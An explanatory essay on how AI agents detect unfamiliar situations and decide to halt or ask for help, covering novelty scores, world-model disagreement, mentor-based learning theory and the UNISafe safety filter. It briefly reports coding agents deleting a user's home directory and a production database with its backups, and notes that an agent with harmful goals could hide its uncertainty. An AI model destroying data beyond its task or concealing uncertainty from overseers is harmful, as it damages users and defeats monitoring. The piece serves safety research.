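# When an agent should halt because its predicted consequences are unfamiliar

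## The decision to halt, and where unfamiliarity can be measured

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out, for example through a robot's motors or commands on a computer. The agent, or the model it uses, learns from data covering some range of situations. Eventually the agent meets a situation outside that range, which engineers call out-of-distribution (OOD). One safeguard is to make the agent halt, which means withholding a proposed action before it takes effect. The agent may then hand the decision to a person or a more capable system (deferral), wait, or switch to a fallback, a default behaviour that its designers assume to be safe, such as landing a drone. Abstention is the broader word for declining to act, with or without asking anyone.

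The trigger for a halt consists of a measured quantity and a threshold. Researchers disagree about which quantity to measure. Some measure how novel the agent's observations are, others measure how uncertain the agent is about what its action will do, and others measure the cost, harm, and reversibility of the predicted effects.

The question has a fairly clear starting point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) separated detecting an unfamiliar situation from responding to it. Detection already had a large literature, but they called the problem of responding "mostly unexplored" for agents that act in the world. They thought asking a person was the natural response, though they noted that in a complex task it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. They also gave an early version of the outcome-based view, in which an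 agent with a model of its environment can predict whether an action would take it out of the region where mistakes are recoverable.

### Four places to measure

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation and proposes an action. If it has a world model (a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action), it can also predict the outcome. Then it acts, and the next observation shows the real outcome. Unfamiliarity can appear at four points in this loop.

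The earliest place to measure unfamiliarity is the observation. Input novelty is a score for how unlike the training data the current observation or state is. It takes little compute, and the agent can calculate it before proposing any action. The score is therefore the same for every action the agent might take next, whether that is reading a file or erasing one.

Unfamiliarity can also be measured in the state-action pair. A robot may be familiar with a staircase and with driving at full speed, but never have driven at full speed on a staircase. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) built a detector that joins the state and the chosen action into one list of numbers. It then measures how far that list is from the combinations seen in normal operation, allowing for how much each number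 usually varies. They included it because an agent can reach unfamiliar state-action combinations while every step remains predictable, and a detector that looks only for surprising results would miss this.

The third point is the predicted outcome. The agent runs its world model on the proposed action and measures either how uncertain the prediction is or how bad the predicted result would be. This is the first point at which the measurement depends on the consequences of the particular action.

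The last place to measure unfamiliarity is prediction error, the gap between the predicted and the observed outcome. The baseline detectors in Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) forecast the coming observations as if all were normal, compare them with what arrives, and raise an alarm when the two diverge. This method is good at detecting changes in how the world behaves, but scoring an action at time *t* requires the state at time *t* + 1, so the action has already happened. A large error is also hard to interpret because, as Mittag and colleagues point out, it may mean that something abnormal occurred, or only that this kind of transition was always difficult to predict.

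So only the first three measurements can prevent an irreversible act. Prediction error can still protect the next act. A driver whose car skids slightly at a gentle touch of the brakes learns something about the road before the next bend, provided the first touch did no damage. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) says an agent should pause when, among other conditions, it has acted and cannot tell whether the action worked. For instance, a web page may be out of date, or a success message may never appear. Pausing then is sensible, but it doesn't undo the step already taken. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of agents built on large language models, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that a warning is useful only if it comes while recovery is still possible, and that deferral may save less as side effects accumulate.

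### Novel, uncertain, dangerous

These three words refer to different cases, but people often use them interchangeably, which causes much of the disagreement about triggers.

Image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of labels, can be confident about novel images and uncertain about familiar ones. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog", because the features it learned were never meant to separate animals from aircraft. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, using each classifier's own uncertainty to detect novel images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images as familiar, more than 60% of novel images were also accepted, on average. The classifiers were also unsure how to label photographs that contained several objects, although such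 photographs were an ordinary part of the training data. When a novel picture was compared with one of these familiar but ambiguous ones, the novel picture received the higher uncertainty score only about 60% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%.

These results concern uncertainty about labels, while a world model's uncertainty is about what will happen next, so the percentages may not apply to world models. The explanation for them still applies, because a model's uncertainty is about what it was trained to predict, and it was not trained to predict whether an input is familiar.

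Danger is distinct from both novelty and uncertainty. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, imagine a delivery drone whose vision system fails to detect an unknown breed of bird far away, and then fails to detect a nearby tree. Missing the bird hardly matters, but missing the tree could bring the drone down, even though the tree may be quite ordinary. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that a degree of uncertainty which is acceptable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. An agent can also be entirely sure that a familiar command will wipe a disk, and running it may still be the worst thing the agent could do.

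Sometimes danger is even the easiest of the three to judge. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. The buyer can know that the book is safer while having almost no idea what the tiger would do.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

There are also two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world or noise in the measurements, and more data would not reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler. The reading shifts a little each time, and later readings are as noisy as earlier ones. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more data would reduce it. His example is a classifier trained on a hundred photographs of dogs and one of a cat, which does badly on cats but would improve with more cat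 photographs.

There is a standard way to separate the two, and it uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit; a certain outcome has zero. Take several models that all fit the training data, and average their predictions. Then:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement between the models

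The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose two models predict whether a gripper will drop a glass. If both give even odds, their average is also even odds, which is one bit of uncertainty. All of it is aleatoric because the models agree on the odds. If one model predicts a drop with certainty and the other predicts a safe grip with certainty, the average is still even odds and one bit, but all of it is epistemic, and another experiment could show which model is right. Disagreement within such a group of models, called an ensemble, is a common measure of how far a world model's predictions go beyond what it has learned.

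A halting agent needs to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty because they call for different help. Lin and colleagues match an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, and a missing fact with a search or deferral to someone who knows. They also show two problems with the scheme. The epistemic term depends on disagreement between models, but a deployed language model is usually a single model, so a naive calculation sets that term to zero and counts ignorance as chance. And an agent facing an unreliable data source can often query it again, which reduces uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

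Researchers disagree about how to define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, compare a definition based on disagreement with one based on how many plausible models remain, and describe a case in which one definition puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum and the other at its minimum. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can cover, and starts instead from the decision at hand and the loss attached to it. That seems a better starting point for halting. The chance of breaking the glass is 2% whether it comes from a slippery surface or from gaps in the model, and a trigger based only on epistemic uncertainty would allow any gamble the agent understood well.

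### When input and outcome come apart

Familiarity of input and familiarity of outcome can vary independently, which gives four cases.

| | Familiar outcome | Unfamiliar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An agent clears temporary files from its own folder, as it has many times before | The agent runs the same routine delete command where someone has mounted a shared disk |
| **Novel input** | A robot crosses a warehouse whose owners have just repainted it | A cleaning robot meets its first pet and proposes to wash it with soap |

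Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, use different terms for much the same distinction. Nasvytis and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, call a change sensory if it alters what the agent observes but not how the environment works, and semantic if it alters how the environment works. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates a sensory change with a system that learned by day and now operates at night, and a semantic change with a change in the friction of a car's tyres.

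The kind of familiarity the trigger measures makes little difference in the top-left and bottom-right cells, but it matters in the other two. A trigger based on input novelty stops the robot in the repainted warehouse for no benefit and lets the delete command run. If the prediction is good, a trigger based on the predicted outcome would let the robot continue and stop the delete command.

Agents have already deleted important data by mistake. In July 2026 OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), described a handful of reports in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model had full access to the machine, with no sandbox (a sealed-off area for running commands) and no automatic review. It tried to create a temporary directory by redefining the HOME setting, which normally points to the user's own directory, and mistakenly deleted the home directory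 itself. A few months earlier, according to the OECD's incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent at a rental-software company misinterpreted a routine task and erased the live database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

Watching outcomes might not have prevented either one. If a world model bases its prediction on what the command is supposed to do, it will predict with little uncertainty that a temporary directory will be removed, and the agent will proceed. The prediction helps only if the model has the relevant fact, which here is the location the command actually points to. But once the agent collects that fact, the input may look unfamiliar as well as the outcome. Whether the shared disk belongs in the "familiar input" row therefore depends partly on whether the agent was set up to check which disks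 are present.

### When asking is worth it

The simplest rule for a single decision compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the action causes harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of asking. Assume for now that the person asked always prevents the harm. Then the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose harm would mean a loss of 1,000 and asking a loss of 5. If an action has a 0.02 chance of harm, its expected loss is 20, so the agent should ask. It should act if the chance is 0.004, since the expected loss is then only 4. The break-even chance is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

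Lin and colleagues trace the idea to a 1970 rule by Chow for classifiers that may decline to answer, in which the penalty for declining sets the threshold. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied similar reasoning to an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook. The program estimated from an email how likely the user was to want an appointment, weighed the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar without asking.

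Real people do not prevent every harm, and a more general version of the rule allows for this. The agent should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose the earlier action has an expected loss of 20 and asking adds a loss of 5. If the person catches nine harms in ten, the remaining expected loss is 2, and the total of 7 is well below 20. If the person catches only one in five, the remaining loss is 16, and the total of 21 makes asking slightly worse than acting. High uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to defer, because the person must also be likely to reduce the loss by more than asking adds.

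Using a novelty score or a measure of outcome uncertainty as a trigger under the rule requires evidence that it rises and falls with *p*, since neither is itself a probability of harm. Neither measure includes *L*, whereas predicted effects can inform estimates of both *p* and *L* if the prediction is right.

Any threshold produces some misses, which are harmful actions that the trigger lets through, and some false alarms, which are halts before harmless actions. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Because most actions are harmless, even a good trigger can produce mostly false alarms. If 20 of 10,000 actions would be harmful, a trigger that catches 95% of the harmful ones and stops 10% of the rest halts 19 harmful actions and 998 harmless ones. Using the losses given above, 5 per question and 1,000 per miss, the 1,017 questions and one miss add up to a loss of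 6,085. The loss would be 20,000 if the agent never asked and 50,000 if it asked every time. The trigger is therefore well worth having, even though about 98% of its halts are false alarms.

Published error rates need careful interpretation because many benchmarks for OOD detection count a detector as correct when it flags any abnormal situation, harmful or not. An alarm about the distant bird counts as a success on such a benchmark, but it is a false alarm when the question is whether to halt. Danesh and Fern report detection delay as well as false alarms. Delay matters because an alarm that arrives one step after an irreversible action is a miss.

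## The case for watching the agent's inputs

An input check takes little compute and runs early, but a large part of its appeal is that it doesn't have to predict consequences. Noticing that a situation is strange is usually easier than working out what will happen in it. A world model also learns from data, so its predictions in unfamiliar situations may be no more reliable than the agent's choices.

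Input checks are also easier to build than detectors that learn from failures, because a novelty score needs only examples of normal operation. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) points out that producing examples of failure would endanger the robot and its surroundings. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) favours predicting consequences, but reports that existing robot monitors commonly estimate risk from current observations or from signals in the robot's policy, the learned rule that selects its actions.

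In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues more generally that when a deployed AI system causes harm, a likely reason is that its situation has changed since training. The system presumably behaved acceptably in training, or nobody would have deployed it. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as a rare fault that testing missed.

Broader training helps, but the world keeps changing, and some situations are ambiguous however well the agent learns. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training data indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. A human supervisor could tell it, but people can't watch every action of every agent, and a supervising AI might make the same mistake as the robot. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations themselves, ask for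 help, and act cautiously until help arrives.

One objection is that an agent with harmful goals would hide its uncertainty. Plaut agrees, and intends the method to help train safe agents rather than to detect unsafe ones. A separate program that scores the observations would at least not depend on the agent's honesty.

### How the scores work

Most novelty scores start with features, which are numbers that a neural network calculates from an observation. The simplest score is the distance between the current features and the nearest ones in the training data. A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a camera's brightness reading averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its tilt averages 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. A brightness of 60 is one standard deviation from average,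 and a tilt of 4 degrees is four. The distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, and nearly all of it comes from the tilt, even though brightness changed by 10 and tilt by only 4.

Density-based detectors estimate how probable an observation is under the training data and flag improbable observations as novel. However, a model that fits the training data better can be worse at detecting novelty. When Li and colleagues deliberately made one model fit its training data less well, its detection of novel images steadily improved. They explain that an image's probability under the training data doesn't show whether the image is more likely to have come from another source.

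Reconstruction scores use a network that compresses an observation and rebuilds it. The network learns to rebuild familiar observations, so a large error suggests a novel one. Römer and colleagues use a related method called random network distillation. They fix one network with random settings and train another to copy its outputs on data from successful runs. The outputs match on familiar observations but tend to differ on novel ones. The score adds up these differences over a short window, because recent robot policies can often handle a brief oddity, but errors build up over a long run of strange observations.

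A one-class method draws a boundary around normal data. Deep SVDD (support vector data description) trains a network to place normal observations close to a central point, then scores each observation by its distance from that point. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, applied Deep SVDD both to raw images and to the features inside an agent's policy. They set thresholds at percentiles of the training scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile, for example, would stop the agent on about 1% of observations like those in training, but it gives no guarantee about how many dangerous observations get through.

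The choice of features matters as much as the choice of score. A policy's own features leave out most irrelevant detail, but they may also leave out something important that the policy never needed. In the video game that Trinh and colleagues used, the agent's features did not seem to represent the coin it was supposed to collect.

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, separates detectors that use a network's final outputs from those that use feature distance or reconstruction error. MaxProb belongs to the first group. A policy gives each available action a probability, and under MaxProb the agent asks for help when the highest probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, an agent whose best action has probability 0.94 goes ahead, and one whose best action has probability 0.40 asks. The check takes almost no extra computation because the policy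 calculates the probabilities anyway.

MaxProb measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take, in the hope that it will be higher in unfamiliar situations. As with image classifiers, uncertainty and unfamiliarity don't always occur together. For instance, a policy can be uncertain in a familiar situation that has several good options. Römer and colleagues describe a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. If the policy gives each side a probability of 0.5, MaxProb with a threshold of 0.6 stops the robot even though both routes are fine.

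Some evidence suggests that the top probability is informative in language models. Plaut describes tests of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 90% were not correct 90% of the time. Higher probabilities still tended to go with correct answers, especially in more capable models, and a trigger needs only that relationship. If a model always gave its correct answers a probability of 90% and its wrong answers 80%, those probabilities would be poor estimates of its accuracy, but a threshold of 85% would separate the two perfectly. However, answering a multiple-choice question is much simpler than choosing the next step in a long task.

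### Heaven or Hell

The theoretical case for asking begins with a problem that an agent can't solve by trial and error, because its first choice is permanent. The agent must choose between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where every step brings a reward of 1, and the other leads to "Hell", where every step brings 0. The agent can't tell in advance which is which. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that guesses will on average collect about 500 less reward than one that knew the answer.

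Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. Some reset the agent periodically, and others assume that it can always get back to any state. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up, so that an agent in Hell counts as a success because it has no better option left.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent a mentor. When the agent asks, the mentor shows which action they would take in the current state, so the agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it.

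### What a mentor makes possible

An agent that asks at every step is safe but not very useful. To ask less often, it must be able to apply an old answer to a new state. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do this when the states are similar, and that the transfer becomes less reliable as they grow less similar. They call this local generalization. Let *s* be the current state, *s′* an earlier state in which the mentor gave an answer, and μ(*s*, *a*) the probability that action *a* avoids catastrophe in state *s*. Then:

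|μ(*s*, mentor's action for *s*) − μ(*s*, mentor's action for *s′*)| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s′*)

The number *L* limits how quickly old advice can become less safe as the input changes. Suppose a doctor has recommended monitoring a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and *L* is 0.1 per millimetre. Using the same advice for a 3.1 mm spot changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. For an 8 mm spot, the change could be as large as 0.5, so the agent should ask the doctor again.

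Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. In their proof, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections and decide by a separate coin flip which of two actions is right in each. An agent that rarely asks never gets an answer for most sections and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

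The mentor's behaviour must therefore follow a pattern that is simple enough to learn. The VC dimension is one measure of how simple a set of possible policies is. It is the largest number of situations for which, for each way of assigning one of two actions to those situations, some policy in the set makes that assignment. The rule "operate if the spot is larger than some cut-off" has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off tells a surgeon to operate on the smaller of two spots and leave the larger alone. The main theorem requires either that the VC dimension is finite and there is some randomness in which states occur, or that a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite, in which case an adversary may choose the states.

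Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can keep both its regret and its number of mentor queries sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than the number of steps. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state. The agent's average shortfall per step therefore approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it queries the mentor.

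The agent works like this:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the stored answers in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the one whose state is closest to the current state.
3. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks occasionally at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

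Because of Step 2, the agent may have to ask even in a state it knows well, if the mentor has never taken the proposed action in a similar state. The theorem therefore supports checking the state and action together more than it supports using a single novelty score for the observation.

The proof chains three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first starts with an algorithm that sees the right answer after every step, and shows that it still makes few mistakes if it sees answers only at random intervals. The second adds the distance check. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check limits how much risk each mistake can add, because the agent acts alone only near a state where the mentor took the same action. The third moves from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. If the reward for each step is at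 most 1, a catastrophe can eliminate at most the reward from the remaining steps, so a small enough total risk also means a small average loss.

The following figures are for a state described by a single number, with *L* = 1. They show how the bounds grow and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Planned steps | Mistakes | Most risk added by each | Total added risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
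| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,000 (10% of steps) |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 million (1% of steps) |

The agent makes more mistakes over the longer period, but the total risk is smaller because the agent sets a stricter distance threshold from the start.

The bounds get much worse as the state includes more numbers. With *n* numbers, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps. If *n* is 10, the bound allows questions on about half of the first million steps, and that share falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as barely sublinear when *n* is large, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They expect that starting with existing data would help considerably, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across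 the whole space.

Regret also compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor is careless, the theorem promises an agent that is about equally careless.

### When there is no one to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor and can only commit, by following a policy it already has, or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. An agent that abstains never finds out what reward committing would have given.

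In this model, unfamiliarity is the distance from a reference point at which committing is known to pay. Rewards must also satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast they can change:

|reward at *x* − reward at *x′*| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x′*)

If *L* is 2, an agent that commits at a distance of 3 from the reference point can lose at most 6, but at a distance of 1,000 it could lose almost 2,000.

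Liaw and Plaut prove two impossibility results, one of which concerns agents that commit on the first round whatever the input, as many standard algorithms do when they begin by trying every option. If extremely distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, such an agent's expected loss is infinite for some rewards that satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

The other result shows that caution cannot always succeed either. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and *L* is 1. Committing might bring 1 every round or −999 every round, and the agent can find out which only by committing. Trying once loses 999 if the payoff is −999, and never trying forgoes a total of 1,000 if the payoff is 1. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when all the inputs are this unfamiliar.

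For less extreme inputs, the algorithm divides a safe-to-explore region around the reference point into small bins. Outside the region the agent always abstains, even though committing might be good there. Inside it, the agent commits unless its past results in the same bin show that committing is harmful, after allowing for noise and variation within the bin. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, which is about 9 for 10,000 rounds and 14 for a million. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, because the share of inputs outside the region shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows.

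The agent can still incur losses inside the region that is "safe to explore", because it learns by trying untested bins. With *L* = 1 and a million rounds, one mistake can cause a loss of about 14. That is acceptable if the losses are money and later gains can make up for them, but not if a loss of 14 represents a patient's death. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single error in their model stops being catastrophic over a long enough period, and suggest that future work might study permanent traps instead.

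### Distances and consequences

Both positive results assume that the agent can calculate the exact distance between two states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its features to detect dogs. A dog received a higher novelty score than a familiar image only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had never required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. An agent relying on those distances would often treat the dog as familiar and carry on without asking.

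Choosing better features improves detection, but it requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect. In tests on larger image classifiers, Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated familiar images from a particular set of novel ones, which improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best features for one kind of novelty could be worse for another, and an agent can't know in advance which kind it will meet.

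Even exact distances would not be enough if nearby states had very different consequences. Suppose a mentor has shown an agent how to fix corrupted data on a test machine by running a reset command, which restores some sample records. The agent then finds corrupted data on a machine whose screen differs only in saying "live" instead of "test", but where the same command erases customers' records. If the distance between the two screens is 0.01, the command's chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 1 to 0 over that distance, so local generalization holds only if *L* is at least 100. The theorem still applies, but its bound on total risk is proportional to *L*. In the single-number case above, the bound fell to 0.1 with 10,000 planned steps, whereas with *L* = 100 it would take a trillion steps to reach the same bound.

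Plaut and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot is larger than 3 mm, they argue, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not really similar, and a better encoding of the X-ray would place them far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need the encoding itself, only a way to measure distance in it. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but most of the practical difficulty remains, because someone still has to find a measure of distance that changes sharply wherever the consequences do. In his agenda, Plaut lists as an open question whether standard novelty detectors do anything like this. He also notes that smoothness assumptions have trouble with near misses, such as two cars passing within inches of each other, because a very similar situation would have been a crash. For the two screens, a suitable distance would have to reflect what the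 reset command does on each machine, and the agent would need a way to find that out before running it.

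## The case for watching what world models predict

An agent with a world model can try to predict what the reset command will do on the live machine, instead of judging by how similar the two screens look. If the agent has several models that all fit its past experience, it can also compare their predictions and halt when they differ too much.

Unlike input novelty, disagreement among world models can depend on the action as well as the situation, so an agent in an unfamiliar folder could read a file but halt before deleting it. Designers don't have to list every danger in advance, because models can disagree about a hazard that nobody thought of. The models can also predict several steps ahead, so the agent may discover that a plan leads to an unfamiliar situation while it still has time to choose another plan.

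### Disagreement between models

Suppose a robot arm is about to push a cup toward the edge of a table, 20 cm away, and five models predict how far the cup will slide. If they predict 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8 cm, the mean is 10 cm and the standard deviation is 0.14 cm, so the robot can push. If they predict 4, 9, 15, 22 and 0 cm, the mean is still 10 cm, but the standard deviation is 7.8 cm and one of the five models predicts that the cup will fall off the table. An agent that used only the mean would treat the two pushes as equally safe.

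Models disagree because their training data doesn't settle every prediction. Engineers usually give every model the same design and much the same data, but start each one from different random settings and show it the examples in a different order. The models make similar predictions where examples are plentiful, because they all have to fit those examples. If examples are scarce, perhaps because the robot has never pushed a cup made of this material, the predictions depend much more on the random settings. More data would bring the predictions together, so this uncertainty is epistemic.

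The models may also agree that the distance the cup will slide is uncertain. If the table is wet in patches, all five might predict a mean of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm. Because the models agree, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the distances follow a bell curve, the cup would still go over the edge about 11% of the time, and a robot that halted only on disagreement would push it anyway. A robot therefore also needs a check for predicted harm.

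### How UNISafe works

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) combined the two checks in a safety filter called UNISafe. The filter runs alongside whatever controls the robot, whether a learned policy or a person, and replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. A world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. A classifier, which learned from labelled recordings, recognises failures such as a collapsed tower.
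2. Several small networks (five for the robot arms) separately predict the next latent state. Each one gives a best guess and a spread around it.
3. The filter calculates how much these predictions disagree.
4. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the filter counts the transition as a failure, whatever the predicted outcome looks like. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using recordings that they had kept out of training.
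5. Reachability analysis works backwards from this enlarged set of failures to find the states from which the robot could no longer avoid one.
6. If the proposed action would lead to such a state, a fallback policy chooses the safest available action instead.

Step 3 measures disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence. It isolates epistemic uncertainty in the usual way, by subtracting the models' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction. However, it uses Rényi entropy, a variant of the standard measure. Seo and colleagues chose a version they could calculate exactly for a mixture of bell curves, which saves time. A desktop computer can produce the latent state and the disagreement score in under 0.1 seconds.

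For five models with equal spreads, the score runs from 0, when their predictions coincide, to about 1.6, when the predictions barely overlap. The cup gives these scores:

| Best guesses (cm) | Each model's own standard deviation | Standard deviation of the guesses | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2, 9.8 | 1 cm | 0.14 cm | 0.01 |
| 4, 9, 15, 22, 0 | 1 cm | 7.8 cm | 1.60 |
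| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 cm | 0 cm | 0 |
| 4, 9, 15, 22, 0 | 8 cm | 7.8 cm | 0.36 |

The second and fourth rows have the same best guesses, but the score is much lower in the fourth because each model predicts a wide range of outcomes, so the predictions overlap. The standard deviation of the guesses is the same in both rows, so it would not show this difference.

Reachability analysis gives each state a value, which is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure:

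value of a state = the smaller of its own safety margin and the value of the best state the robot can reach next

Suppose a robot has pulled a block halfway out of a tower, and the tower is standing firmly, with a safety margin of 0.8. Pulling further leads to a state with a value of −0.2, and pushing the block back leads to a state with a value of 0.3. The current state therefore has a value of 0.3, because the robot can still push the block back. Now suppose the models disagree so much about the result of pushing it back that the value of that option falls to −0.5. The best option now has a value of −0.2, so the current state is unsafe even though the tower is standing. The filter would then try to keep the robot from pulling the block halfway out. There are too many latent states to check one by one, so Seo and colleagues approximate the values by reinforcement learning on runs that the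 world model generates.

The robot usually keeps moving after a halt of this kind, and nobody has to answer a question. But the fallback action can be unpredictable too, so in an appendix Seo and colleagues add a rule that the robot stops and requests human help if the models' predictions for that action also disagree too much. They demonstrated the rule with a robot removing blocks from a Jenga tower. When they changed the colour of the target block, the disagreement stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training data, the robot stopped. We would want the same behaviour in the repainted warehouse, where a change in appearance matters only if it makes the predictions unreliable.

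### Familiar-looking mistakes

Seo and colleagues score the whole transition, rather than just checking whether the predicted next state is familiar, because a world model can turn an unfamiliar action into a familiar-looking result. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model imagined the car driving into that region, the car reappeared in a safe part of the map a moment later. A novelty check on the predicted state would have found nothing wrong, because a picture of a car in a safe place is ordinary, even though the combination of starting state and action was unusual.

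They tested this with a similar car and 1,000 training runs, none of which entered the dangerous region. Because they knew the car's exact physics, they could work out which states were truly unsafe. The filter recognised 56% of unsafe states with a density score for the latent state alone, 87% with a density score for the state and action, and 95% with the disagreement score. The disagreement score wrongly rejected somewhat more of the safe states, so its overall advantage over the density score for the state and action was small. The difference was larger when the filters had to steer. The car stayed safe in 97% of runs with the disagreement score, 77% with the density score for the state and action, and 64% with the density score for the state alone.

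### Tests on robot arms

In a harder test, a simulated Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Its ordinary policy often failed. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions with each of several filters. LatentSafe uses the same kind of reachability analysis as UNISafe but considers only the failures its classifier detects. SafeOnly learns from successful runs and treats everything else as unfamiliar. TotalUncertainty is a version of UNISafe that measures the variance of the models' best guesses.

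| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| SafeOnly | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| TotalUncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding the Jensen-Rényi measure of disagreement to the known failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%. The simpler variance measure would prevent two more failures per 100 attempts but leave 20 more tasks unfinished. It is the better choice only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished task, which might be true for a surgical robot but probably isn't for one that stacks toy blocks. Even the Jensen-Rényi version replaced more than a third of the policy's actions.

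The hardware test used a Franka arm and a Jenga tower. The training data consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures, and 150 runs of random movement that never touched the tower. Seo and colleagues then replayed, with a filter, 50 action sequences that had previously knocked the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though the researchers had given LatentSafe a stricter threshold to make the comparison fair.

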